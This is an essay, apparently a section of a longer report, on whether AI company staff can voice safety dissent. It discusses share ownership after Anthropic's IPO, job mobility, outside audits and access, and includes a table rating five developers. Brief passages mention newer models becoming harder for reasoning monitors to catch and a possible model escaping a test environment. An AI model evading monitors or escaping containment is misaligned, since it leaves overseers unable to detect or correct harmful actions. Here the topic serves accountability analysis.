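AI researchers depend on their employers for very large sums of money, but can replace their salaries more easily than most dissenters in earlier industries could. Anthropic's share offering affected both their dependence and their ability to do without a salary. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At that price, a researcher with 20,000 vested shares and another 20,000 due over the next two years would have owned $1.66 million in stock and been due to receive the same amount again.

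If she resigns, she keeps the vested shares. Once any waiting period ends, she can sell them on the stock market without the company's help, whereas OpenAI could threaten to exclude former staff from its occasional share sales. The money could support her for years while she criticises Anthropic. But she would lose the unvested shares, and that loss grows with the share price. By early December Anthropic's shares had risen about 45% above the offer price, which would make her unvested shares worth roughly $2.4 million. Her colleagues would own shares too, and might resent a warning that lowered the price.

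Employees can often find another job easily. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. Wang had been an intern at OpenAI and led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before returning in 2025, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies AI misalignment. California also refuses to enforce most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, although Google DeepMind's staff in London can't rely on that. Korbak, Wang and Balesni are successful specialists, and a less sought-after employee, or one on a work visa, may have fewer choices.

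Competition for staff helps a researcher who thinks her own company is careless, because a more careful one may hire her. It helps her less if she thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet. She could then work for a non-profit, a university or a government, but probably for much less money. It is also too early to know whether another developer would hire someone OpenAI had accused of mishandling secrets.

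### Colleagues who agree

There seems to be no public survey of AI company staff like Boeing's on undue pressure, so signatures and public statements are the best available evidence. The July statement on pacing shows that many employees share a concern about AI, but not how many would oppose their employer's next training run.

The auditors could ask staff that directly in an anonymous survey. They could also ask whether staff had kept quiet about a safety problem in the past year and, if so, what staff thought would have happened if they had spoken up. The auditors would be well placed to use the same wording at every company, which would avoid the difficulty of comparing Boeing's two surveys.

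### What outsiders can check

Outsiders could test some of the claims that AI employees make. Suppose a company plants 100 harmful actions in its tests, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches 95 of them with last year's model but only 80 with this year's. An auditor could repeat the test to settle whether the newer model is harder to monitor, though not whether the company should keep training. Korbak worked on a real problem of this kind at OpenAI, investigating why its Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

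Forecasts of AI's dangers are harder to check than Exxon's climate projections. Supran and colleagues could compare Exxon's projections with decades of temperature records, but a forecast of human extinction could not be confirmed in time to be useful. An employee who makes such a forecast can still use it to make nearer-term predictions, such as that the next model will escape a particular kind of test environment. Those predictions could be proved wrong within months. If they proved right, outsiders would have more reason to take her larger forecast seriously, though they would still be trusting her judgement about something new.

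All of this requires access. Nolan argued that the OpenAI dismissals showed that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but only because OpenAI gave it access. Altman then promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's risk reports, and has sections on choosing the reviewers and on what they may see.

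Courts may force AI developers to disclose more. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the break-in. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could demand internal e-mails, as patients did from Merck. Anthropic's prospectus told investors that errors or misalignment in its systems "may result in real-world consequences". Employees and shareholders can now compare what the company tells investors with what they see.

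The table's ratings of each developer are based on public evidence up to early December 2026. Where a rating is "unknown", the developer may as easily have a good internal system as a bad one.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside recipient with power to stop or delay | Partial: board committee and EU | Partial: mainly the EU | Partial: mainly the EU | Partial: mainly the EU | Partial: mainly the EU |
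| Formal dissent procedure | Partial | Partial | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Legal protection | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Freedom from gags and publication control | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent in one known case | Unknown |
| Income that does not depend on the employer | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Colleagues who dissent too | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unknown |
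| Evidence outsiders can check | Partial | Partial | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

No developer earns a "present" for any condition.

### Do AI staff speak freely, or only when the company agrees?

There is a good case that AI employees speak more freely than employees in any of the earlier industries did. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. No serving tobacco or oil scientist in the earlier cases did anything comparable. At Philip Morris, DeNoble could not discuss his rat research even at the company's research meetings. Korbak and colleagues had good reason to be bitter about their dismissal from OpenAI, yet they wrote that until then staff there could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly".

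A sceptic would say that this freedom mostly covers opinions the company already holds. Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, himself argued for slowing down, saying that an extra year or two spent on alignment "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). When an employee speaks out about a danger that her chief executive also sees, her case doesn't show how much disagreement the company will accept.

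Disputes over particular decisions have gone less smoothly. Hitzig resigned from OpenAI before she publicly criticised its advertising. Beiermeister opposed the company's plan for erotica internally and lost her job, and she and OpenAI dispute the reason. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic openly supported SB 53, and Transformer found that no individual AI company had overtly opposed it.

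The sceptics better explain how staff talk about strategy. Hubinger's public admission that Anthropic lacked a plan for superintelligence is a partial exception, but he did not ask the company to stop. Stronger evidence of freedom to dissent would be a researcher who publicly opposed a training run her employer was determined to start, and still had her job and good prospects a year later.
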